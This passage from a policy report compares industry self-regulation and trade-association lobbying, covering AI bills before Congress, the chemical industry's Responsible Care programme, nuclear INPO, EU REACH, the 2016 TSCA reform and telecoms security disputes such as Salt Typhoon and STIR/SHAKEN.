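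Cimino also wrote that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any safety law that didn't restrict the states. This may be the best defence of the draft, because a lobbyist who wants a bill to pass has to write for the legislators whose votes are in doubt. The text may therefore differ from what Anthropic would choose for itself. Anthropic was still prepared to propose it, though, and legislators who started from it would probably have ended with something even weaker. Anthropic also can't blame the draft's weaknesses on a reluctant fellow member, as it could with an association's letter, because nobody else had to agree to it.

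### Associations and the current federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Stronger state laws |
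|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Evaluators who meet federal requirements | Largely barred |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | Largely barred |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent organisations | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent organisations; developers need approval before release | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Allowed |

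Associations have taken clearer positions on preemption than on these bills. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original FRONTIER Act. CCIA's absence is weak evidence of opposition, since Trahan's staff chose whom to quote. In late November it was still unclear whether CCIA would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals are so new that associations have had little time to respond.

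Earlier statements suggest that associations might accept some safety duties in exchange for a national rule. ITI praised the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which paired mandatory audits with a bar on new state rules, and BSA's July letter to senators paired incident reporting with preemption. Both were therefore willing to discuss the kinds of duty that BSA had fought in California. Anthropic offered Congress much the same exchange in its draft, with more detail on safety. In October, the company and the associations were closer on preemption than their records on state bills suggest. They may now be further apart, depending on how Anthropic rewrites its draft.

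The current proposals offer the industry less of what it asked for. Associations and most large developers had campaigned for well over a year for federal law to override state laws, but Trahan announced on 19 November that her revised bill would let state laws with stronger protections survive. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption in all three proposals "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". A summer of incidents involving AI agents, public warnings from companies' own employees and an election that gave Democrats the House explain this shift better than any letter from an association or a developer. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, so preemption could easily return in exchange for more votes.

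Without waiting for Congress, the White House's new AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That deadline is more than three years before the date that BSA called premature in California.

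## What does the chemical industry's record show?

The American chemical industry's trade association ran a joint safety programme for about fifteen years before it required outside auditors. Thousands of plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare members with non-members, and results before and after the audit requirement. The studies suggest that members had fewer serious accidents but did no better on pollution, and perhaps did worse. Nobody has comparable evidence on AI companies. In 2016 the association accepted a stricter federal law in return for limits on what states could do.

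### No iron fist

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

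Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted it in the United States in 1989 and required every member to take part. In the late 1990s its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, but a company could avoid the programme by staying out of the association.

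Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergencies, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and the later use of products. They prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

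Checking was weak. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by 2000. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

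Outsiders found it hard to check plants' policies for themselves. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 per cent responded, and that only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association added reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

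### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry:

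relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than its peers. Members tended to have worse scores than non-members when the programme began, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, but in the wrong direction for a programme that promised to reduce pollution.

In a second comparison, which used total emissions, companies outside the association cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members sped up by less than two points. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so a member could publish a large reduction even if the programme had contributed nothing.

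King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. When they compared the same companies before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although few companies had switched. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

The larger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. A simple comparison would understate the programme's effect if the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to learn from others, and overstate it if companies joined when they were already planning to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution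 at the plant under study.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the working-paper version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, illustrates the method with Dow. If local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less because it must do some of the work anyway, but those rules give it no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its other plants.

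The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The working paper had found increases of only 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

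A safety programme could raise pollution by reducing the pressure on its members, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Companies could all answer their critics by saying they belonged to Responsible Care, even though some would otherwise have had more convincing answers than others. An association that speaks for its members in a legislature can hide their differences in a similar way.

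### Why accidents fell anyway

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

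This estimate calls for some caution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* shows that member plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The benefit appears only once a statistical model estimates how many accidents members would have had outside the programme. The model puts that figure at 4.31 a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate among non-members. Members' plants may well have been more dangerous, but that is a very large difference to attribute to unusual hazards.

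The data contained only 304 accidents, and the main result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient test. The effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all. When members were matched with similar non-members, a simpler method, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Membership probably prevented accidents, but the 69 per cent figure looks too high.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to who pays and who benefits. A company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant and lowers its insurance and legal costs. Machine guards and closer attention from managers are often enough, and workers have strong reasons to cooperate. Cutting toxic releases, however, may require a company to redesign its production process. Many of the releases were legal, so most of the benefit of cutting them went to the neighbours.

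The programme's peer pressure suited the first problem better. Chief executives signed the safety reports and faced their counterparts at regional meetings, so ignoring a hazard that was cheap to fix was embarrassing. A company was less likely to rebuild a plant to avoid embarrassment.

### The auditors arrive

The ACC approved compulsory third-party certification in June 2002. Members had to obtain it from 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. The evaluations seem to have contributed to the change. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had been credited in a federal report with directly helping to improve the programme.

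Third-party certification, the obvious remedy, made no measurable difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared the change in accidents at member plants after 2005 with the change at other plants and found no significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made the same comparison for emissions and also found no significant effect.

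| Study | What it measured | Plants and years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Members' pace of cutting pollution | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | No faster than others, perhaps slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Effect of membership on toxic pollution | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9 per cent higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Effect of membership on serious accidents | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants |
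| Li and colleagues | Effect of certification on accidents | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant change |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Effect of certification on emissions | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant change |

Serious accidents are rare, so the first of the two certification studies could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions study is harder to dismiss. The most likely reason for its result is that the auditors were certifying a management system, a cycle of planning, checking and correcting. Members could choose between two standards, but both described such a system, and an auditor could confirm that a company had one without asking how much pollution it released. The yearly audits in Illinois's AI law have a similar weakness.

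Certification may also have come too late to affect accidents. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues found that between 1995 and 2010 members' plants no longer had significantly fewer accidents than comparable plants. The early benefit may have faded, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

### What the nuclear operators did differently

American nuclear utilities faced a crisis like the one Bhopal caused for chemical companies when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. Nine months later they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from a utility executive's remark that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another serious accident at any one plant could have closed them all.

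INPO does far more checking than Responsible Care did. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described INPO's methods in 2011. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years, spending five to six weeks on each inspection. Some were permanent staff and others came from rival utilities, never the one under inspection. INPO had about 400 employees and an annual budget of $99 million, roughly 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's recent revenue.

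INPO graded every site from 1 to 5. Each year its president showed the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room, and any executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote an executive from Rees's book calling this "management by embarrassment".

Utilities with poor grades faced financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer charged lower premiums for sites with good grades, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO could also report serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant.

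These pressures worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several of its top managers lost their jobs. INPO had helped to remove the leaders of one of its own members, which is hard to imagine TechNet or CCIA doing.

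INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees found that the inspectors then softened their language because chief executives worried about what the reports might reveal. INPO later restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its former head James Ellis says discussions became more candid. The drawback is that the public has to trust a process it can't see.

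Critics thought the regulator trusted it too much. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The two bodies still work closely, and they jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety.

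American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after 1979. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply, and reactors went from producing under half of their potential output in the early 1970s to about 91 per cent in 2010. But every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with. Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers, stricter federal oversight and new payment schemes that rewarded reliable plants. INPO's methods look much stronger than Responsible Care's, but the statistical evidence for their effect is weaker.

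INPO also doesn't lobby for the nuclear industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought this separation essential after looking at the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both writes safety standards for oil companies and lobbies for them. For years API led the opposition to a federal rule requiring every offshore operator to run a full safety management system. The government imposed the rule in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

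Some oil companies were already doing more than their association would accept as law. Shell prepared a "safety case", a detailed argument that a rig's hazards were under control, even in American waters, where nobody required it, and encouraged others to do the same. This shows that API's position was weaker than the practice of at least one of its largest members, though it doesn't prove that Shell lobbied for a binding rule. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* quotes the commission's conclusion that API, which works by consensus, was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution".

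### REACH: what counts as getting your way?

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards. Companies also need permission to keep using some of the most dangerous substances.

The European chemical association, Cefic, tried to lighten these duties while the European Parliament was debating them in 2005. Its *European Parliament Environment Committee vote takes REACH back in wrong direction* objected to a proposal that companies should have to renew each permission every five years, and welcomed lighter requirements for chemicals made in small quantities. The final law was close to what Cefic wanted on both points. Officials set a review date for each permission case by case, and companies that make less than ten tonnes of a substance supply less data. Small companies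 make many of those substances, however, so they also had a reason to want lighter requirements.

Cefic is difficult to separate from its largest members in this period. When the European Commission published its proposal in 2003, Cefic's president was Eggert Voscherau, the deputy chairman of BASF, so an official who heard from Cefic and BASF was hearing partly from the same person.

A later attempt to revise REACH shows that counting an association's successes can be misleading. In April 2025 the Commission presented its ideas to national officials. Agence Europe's *European Commission's proposals for revising REACH regulation* (2025) reports that the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, compared these ideas with a ten-point plan from Cefic and found that they included seven of the ten points. One was an extra analysis of the options before officials start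 to regulate a substance. The EEB's *Cefic asks included in Commission's proposals shared during CARACAL 54 meeting* (2025) calls this another chance for industry to stop or delay a rule.

Yet Cefic attacked the same proposals. CIRS's *EU Chemical Industry Groups Question REACH Revision Proposal* reports that Cefic objected together with the associations for construction chemicals and fragrances. Under the Commission's plan, registrations would expire after ten years, and the EU's chemicals agency could cancel those with inadequate data. In *REACH Revision*, Germany's chemical association, VCI, dismissed the extra analysis as a "fig leaf" and called it "rather worthless" beside the stricter measures under discussion. The other parts of the package may have mattered more to the companies than the seven requests out of ten that it met.

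The associations then avoided the stricter measures altogether. Citing Le Monde, Faulkner reported in May in *European Commission Puts Plans to Tighten Chemical Regulations on Hold* (2026) that the Commission had abandoned the revision because of industry pressure and economic worries. The existing duties stayed in force, so this did not dilute the law, but the public did not get the protections that the Commission had promised in 2020. Industry also lost the chance of a revision that only simplified the rules, which Germany's general industry federation had requested in *Chemicals Policy Guidelines 2025* (2025).

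REACH lets governments exempt substances needed for defence "in specific cases". In a separate proposal in 2025, the Commission sought to narrow the law's scope by deleting those words, as Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation* explains.

Individual companies are much less visible than associations in the dispute over the revision. *Change of tides in European chemical legislation* (Ujaczki and Backmann, 2025) discusses how to reconcile environmental aims with keeping manufacturing in Europe, but the two Roche employees who wrote it did so as individuals, in a scientific journal. If other companies wanted a stricter REACH than Cefic did, Cefic's statements would not show it.

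### The American bargain of 2016

American law had been much weaker. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring anyone to review them. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to choose the least burdensome method that would work. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, largely because the EPA had not shown that the ban met this requirement. The agency rarely used this power again, and states began to pass their own laws.

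In 2009 the ACC published principles for modernising the Act. It had good commercial reasons. Its members faced different rules in different states, and some retailers had started to drop chemicals that worried their customers. A federal regulator that people trusted could help with both problems, especially if its decisions overrode the states'. This override, known as preemption, became one of the hardest parts of the negotiations.

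Companies didn't all want the same law. Seventh Generation, which sells plant-based household products, campaigned for stricter rules than the ACC favoured. It was much smaller than Dow or BASF, so it doesn't fit the theory that large companies gain most from regulation. But it had already built its business on safer ingredients, so a strict law would have cost its competitors more.

In March 2015 Hearst Newspapers reported that the file properties of a draft Senate bill listed the ACC as the document's origin. Senator Tom Udall, one of the sponsors, denied that the association had written the bill. The file properties suggest that the ACC worked on the bill's text, as Anthropic later did with its draft AI bill, but they can't show who proposed which clause.

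Congress passed the reform in June 2016 with support from both parties. The table compares the two versions of the Act.

| Test | 1976 Act | 2016 reform | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No duty to review existing chemicals | EPA must review them in order of priority | Strengthening |
| Force of the duty | EPA must choose the least burdensome restriction | No such condition; EPA ignores cost when judging risk | Strengthening |
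| Outside checking | New chemicals can go on sale if EPA doesn't object | EPA must reach a decision on safety first | Strengthening |
| Timing | No deadlines for existing chemicals | About three years for a review and two for a rule, with extensions | Strengthening |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties | Adds a crime of knowingly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury | Strengthening |
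| State powers | States can usually act until EPA does | States must usually wait once EPA starts reviewing a high-priority chemical | Dilution |

The bargain included limited preemption of state law. States could not impose new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA was reviewing it, and they generally had to accept the result if the agency then found the chemical safe or regulated it. But states kept the restrictions they had imposed before 22 April 2016, and California kept its older law requiring warnings about toxic chemicals. The ACC therefore supported a stronger federal law than the one its members had operated under for decades, and in return gained some protection from state regulation.

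The deal's value depended on whether the EPA used the new law. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported, which it had failed to do under the old Act. The ACC had accepted the new law but opposed the ban because some chlorine producers relied on asbestos.

Since then, the bargain has been shifting in the industry's favour. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the asbestos ban, though it dropped the idea within weeks. That September the EPA proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of judging the substance as a whole, an approach the ACC had long preferred. The 2016 reform had let the EPA charge companies fees for its reviews for only ten years, so in 2026 the agency needed Congress to renew the fees. That gave the industry an opportunity to ask for changes to the law.

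### Where the comparison with AI fails

The accident and pollution studies suggest that joint programmes work best when a company benefits from its own precautions. The closest match in AI is preventing theft of a model's weights. This protects a developer's most valuable asset, so developers have good reason to share security advice and follow it. Stopping a customer from using a model to help build a weapon mainly protects strangers, much as cutting toxic emissions does, so peer pressure without outside checks on results would probably achieve less.

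INPO's success would be hard to copy. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, lists the advantages that nuclear utilities had: they served different regions and competed little, they used nearly the same technology, and they had few trade secrets. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so an engineer from OpenAI could not easily spend two weeks inspecting Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum has few members, as INPO does, but no regulator has a general power to close their operations.

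AI developers may also have less to fear from one another's accidents than nuclear utilities did. Utilities feared that one more accident would end nuclear power because the country could generate electricity in other ways. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments consider too important to lose, so banks have less reason to police one another. An AI disaster might lead to a general halt, but the more businesses and armies depend on AI, the less developers need to fear a halt.

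Similar evidence would be much harder to collect for AI. The public register of toxic emissions let researchers see that non-members were cutting their pollution at least as fast as members of the chemical association. Without it, the association could have credited Responsible Care with the industry's falling pollution. There is no similar record of AI incidents that counts the same events in the same way at every company, and six or seven developers are too few for the statistical methods that worked on 3,000 plants. Their models also change too quickly for simple year-to-year comparisons. Researchers evaluating an AI industry programme would have to rely more on inspecting individual companies, which the companies can refuse to allow unless a law gives outsiders access.

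## What does the telecoms industry's record show?

Telephone companies compete for customers but have to carry one another's calls, so their industry bodies have written common technical standards for decades. Those bodies have been less consistent about whether the law should require companies to use such standards. In 2019 the main American associations supported a law that required caller authentication. In 2025 the regulator withdrew basic cybersecurity duties after the associations asked it to.

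### The Salt Typhoon ruling

In September 2024 the press revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American phone networks. The hackers could locate millions of people and record their calls, according to a letter in *Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr's FCC to Weaken Cybersecurity Protections* (Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, 2025).

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, responded on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires carriers to ensure that nobody intercepts calls within their "switching premises" without legal authority. The FCC ruled that this law required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. Carriers would have to limit each employee's access, replace default passwords, require strong ones and use multifactor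 authentication, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). They would also have to patch known flaws. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have made a much wider group of companies write and follow cybersecurity plans.

Three associations petitioned against the ruling on 18 February: CTIA for mobile carriers, NCTA for cable companies and USTelecom for broadband providers. They argued that the ruling didn't fit the text or purpose of the 1994 law. In July they met FCC officials and called the duties "onerous and vague", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Groups Ask FCC to Rescind Certain Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The privacy group EPIC defended the ruling and said it was "a cynical turn" that the carriers whose networks had failed were now obstructing the remedy, according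 to Communications Daily's *Major Trade Associations Urge FCC to Overturn Salt Typhoon Ruling* (2025).

On 20 November 2025 the FCC voted 2 to 1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules, and gave its reasons in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The legal objection had some merit, because the 1994 law does refer to switching premises and the FCC had consulted nobody before ruling. But the FCC also wrote that the proper way to implement the law was to propose rules and invite comments. It could have done that with the rules it had already drafted, yet it withdrew them before the comment period began.

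This was dilution on nearly every test, since the FCC withdrew duties without putting a general duty in their place. It is less clear how much the associations contributed. Brendan Carr, who chaired the FCC by November, had dissented from the ruling in January, a month before the associations filed their petition. The new majority might well have reversed the ruling anyway, though the associations gave the FCC legal arguments and a list of voluntary improvements to cite.

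### Promises without names

The associations' lawyers said in a letter on 16 October that carriers had sped up patching, tightened access controls, searched harder for intruders and agreed to share more information. The FCC treated these commitments as a reason to withdraw the duties, but did not name the carriers that had made them.

| Speaker | Request or promise | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
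| CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom | Withdraw the ruling | Their petition and letters |
| Unnamed carriers, through the associations | Voluntary security improvements | Very little without the carriers' names |
| AT&T and Verizon | Said in December 2024 that their networks were secure | Neither gave the Senate Commerce Committee the evidence it requested |

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2026) records a hearing two weeks after the vote, at which Robert Mayer of USTelecom defended the associations' position. Senator Ben Ray Luján listed the duties on passwords, authentication and patching and asked which had been too burdensome. Mayer replied that they were "not burdensome". Luján then asked whether USTelecom's members would share their cybersecurity plans with the committee. Mayer said he worked for a trade association and could not say what its members were willing to share.

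That answer was probably accurate, but it shows a weakness in accepting promises through an association. Although USTelecom could ask the FCC on its members' behalf to remove a duty, it couldn't commit them to proving that they had done the work voluntarily.

Mayer also told senators that a checklist would not have helped, because the hackers had got past advanced defences. The FCC undercut this in the same order that gave the associations what they wanted, writing that the attackers had exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses" rather than undiscovered flaws. Mayer's better argument was that rules can divert security staff into paperwork and make companies afraid to report problems. Debra Jordan, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, made the reasonable suggestion that carriers should answer for default passwords and missing patches, but not for an attack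 that nobody could have predicted.

The individual companies were hardly more open. According to a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, AT&T and Verizon acknowledged hiring Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to assess the breach. They cited its work to support their claims but refused to hand over the reports. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell asked for a hearing with both chief executives and accused the companies of stopping Mandiant from cooperating. Total Telecom reported that none of the three companies had commented publicly. But AT&T and Verizon had made their claims by name, so a senator knew whom to ask for proof and could draw conclusions from the refusal.

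The dispute continued through 2026. In July, GAO decided that the FCC's reversal was legally a rule, so the FCC should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO did not judge whether the reversal was wise.

In September Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz proposed a voluntary alternative. A group of officials and industry representatives would write best practices within 18 months and set up independent certification that carriers could choose to use (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity in response*). The *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let the industry members choose one of the two co-chairs. It would also require members to disclose relevant financial interests publicly and stay out of votes that would directly benefit their employers, safeguards that the EU's committee on AI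 standards lacks.

Warner had criticised the FCC a year earlier for abandoning "meaningful, enforceable" standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Responds to FCC Rollback of Salt Typhoon Cybersecurity Rules*, 2025). Cruz opposes what he calls rigid mandates, so a voluntary scheme may have been the most he would accept. EPIC objects that the bill would also limit companies' liability and the states' power to enforce their own laws (*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State*). *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Republicans on the Commerce Committee advanced the bill on 18 November, but Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January, boycotted the meeting.

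### Signing phone calls

The associations behaved very differently over fraudulent calls. Internet telephony made it cheap to place millions of automated calls and display a false number, so a fraudster could appear to be calling from a bank or the tax office. Engineers responded with two standards, together known as STIR/SHAKEN. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body, wrote STIR, which defines a digital signature for calls. Two industry bodies, ATIS and the SIP Forum, wrote SHAKEN, which sets out how phone companies use the signature.

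The caller's phone company attaches a signed token containing both phone numbers, the time and one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's company checks the signature. A valid signature shows which company signed the token, but the caller may still be a fraudster.

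ATIS published the SHAKEN framework in January 2017, yet few calls carried signatures two years later. A simple example shows why. Suppose ten equally large networks call one another evenly, and a signature works only if the networks at both ends have adopted the system. If *n* networks adopt it, the share of calls they can verify is

(*n* / 10)²

If calls are spread evenly across ten networks of equal size, the first network to pay for a system that verifies calls can verify only those between its own customers, or 1 per cent of the total. Five networks can verify 25 per cent and nine can verify 81 per cent. The tenth adds 19 percentage points while the first adds only one, so no network wants to be first. The incentives are even worse in practice because the caller's company pays to sign the call, but the recipient, who may be a rival's customer, benefits. Some small companies also made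 money by carrying fraudulent calls.

The FCC first tried persuasion. In November 2018 its chairman, Ajit Pai, wrote to more than a dozen companies individually, asking them to adopt the system within about a year and to explain their plans. Their replies were public, so outsiders could see what each carrier had promised. Several large carriers had begun exchanging signed calls by early 2020, but others had made little progress.

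By then Congress had passed the TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019. It gave the FCC 18 months to make phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks. Companies with older equipment had to take "reasonable measures" to develop a solution. The Act also banned companies from charging consumers a separate fee for the service.

CTIA and USTelecom both supported the Act. Their largest members had already spent money on the system and needed other carriers to adopt it, so a legal duty to do so made their investment more valuable. Smaller carriers and their associations asked for more time, and the FCC gave companies with up to 100,000 lines two extra years, until June 2023. The delay weakened the rule modestly, and fraudsters took advantage of it. The FCC then shortened the extension by a year for some of these companies after finding that a subset of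 small companies was carrying a growing share of illegal calls.

So industry bodies wrote the technical minimum, and the main associations accepted a law that enforced it. But the law left a large gap, because a call loses its signature if it passes through older equipment. In monthly figures from TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, fewer than half of calls still had a signature on arrival in 2024, three years after the main deadline. In April 2025 the FCC proposed to require authentication on older networks too.

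The effect on unwanted calls is harder to judge. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. But YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and nearly 53 billion in 2024. YouMail's estimate includes legal calls such as appointment reminders, and people may stop complaining when they think it does no good. Call blocking and prosecutions increased over the same years, so neither figure isolates the effect of signatures.

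### Tracing the calls back

USTelecom, which later fought the Salt Typhoon ruling, set up the Industry Traceback Group in 2015 and runs it. The group finds out who placed illegal calls. The TRACED Act required the FCC to register a single private consortium for this work, and in 2020 the FCC chose USTelecom's group.

A phone company usually knows only which company handed it a call. The group's staff therefore ask the recipient's company where the call came from, then ask the company it names, and so on until they reach the source. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each step, which could take months. Cooperation was voluntary at first, but the FCC now requires companies to answer within 24 hours.

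In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, discouraging them from voting in the state's primary. The industry's traceback group traced the calls to Lingo Telecom. Lingo had signed them with an A rating, which vouches for the caller's right to use the number on display, although the caller had no such right. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. Recipients got no warning from the signature, but the group could still trace the calls because every company along the route kept records and had to answer its requests.

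USTelecom's members had good reason to help trace illegal calls. The calls annoy their customers and come mostly from other companies, so tracing them exposes outsiders more often than members. An investigation of Salt Typhoon would have exposed the largest members' own failures.

### Testing mobile equipment

A phone bought in Brazil works in Japan because almost every mobile network follows specifications from 3GPP, a partnership that regional standards bodies formed in 1998. It now has seven partners, from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Companies join through one of these partners and send engineers to working groups, which first agree on what a feature should do, then on the design and finally on the detailed messages that devices exchange. A group called SA3 handles security. The groups normally decide by consensus, but they can also vote, and a proposal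 then needs 71 per cent to pass.

3GPP publishes each proposal under the name of the company that submitted it. Researchers can therefore see who proposed a security feature and whether it was adopted, which they can't do for the European committee on AI standards.

3GPP has made mobile networks safer. Its 5G specifications, for example, allow a phone to encrypt the permanent identifier that earlier phones sometimes sent unencrypted. But operators can leave some protections off. The specifications require equipment to be able to detect tampering with users' data, and let each operator decide whether to turn that feature on.

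In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, launched a scheme for checking the security of network equipment. Auditors review how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products. An accredited laboratory then tests a product against security requirements that 3GPP wrote. The manufacturer can show the results to operators, which decide whether they are good enough.

Britain decided that voluntary measures weren't enough. A government review in 2019 found that telecoms companies had too little incentive to pay for security, partly because customers cared more about price and quality. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021, and detailed regulations took effect in October 2022.

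| | GSMA's scheme | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Manufacturers that choose to | Public telecoms providers; the detailed regulations exempt the smallest |
| What it covers | How manufacturers develop equipment, and the equipment itself | How providers design, buy, run and monitor their networks |
| Who checks | Auditors and laboratories | Ofcom, the telecoms regulator |
| Cost of failure | Operators may buy elsewhere | Fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover |

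The law's main advantage is that it covers what happens after an operator installs the equipment. A router can pass every laboratory test and still let in an intruder years later because nobody changed the password or installed a patch. Salt Typhoon exploited this sort of weakness, so the GSMA's tests alone could not have stopped it.

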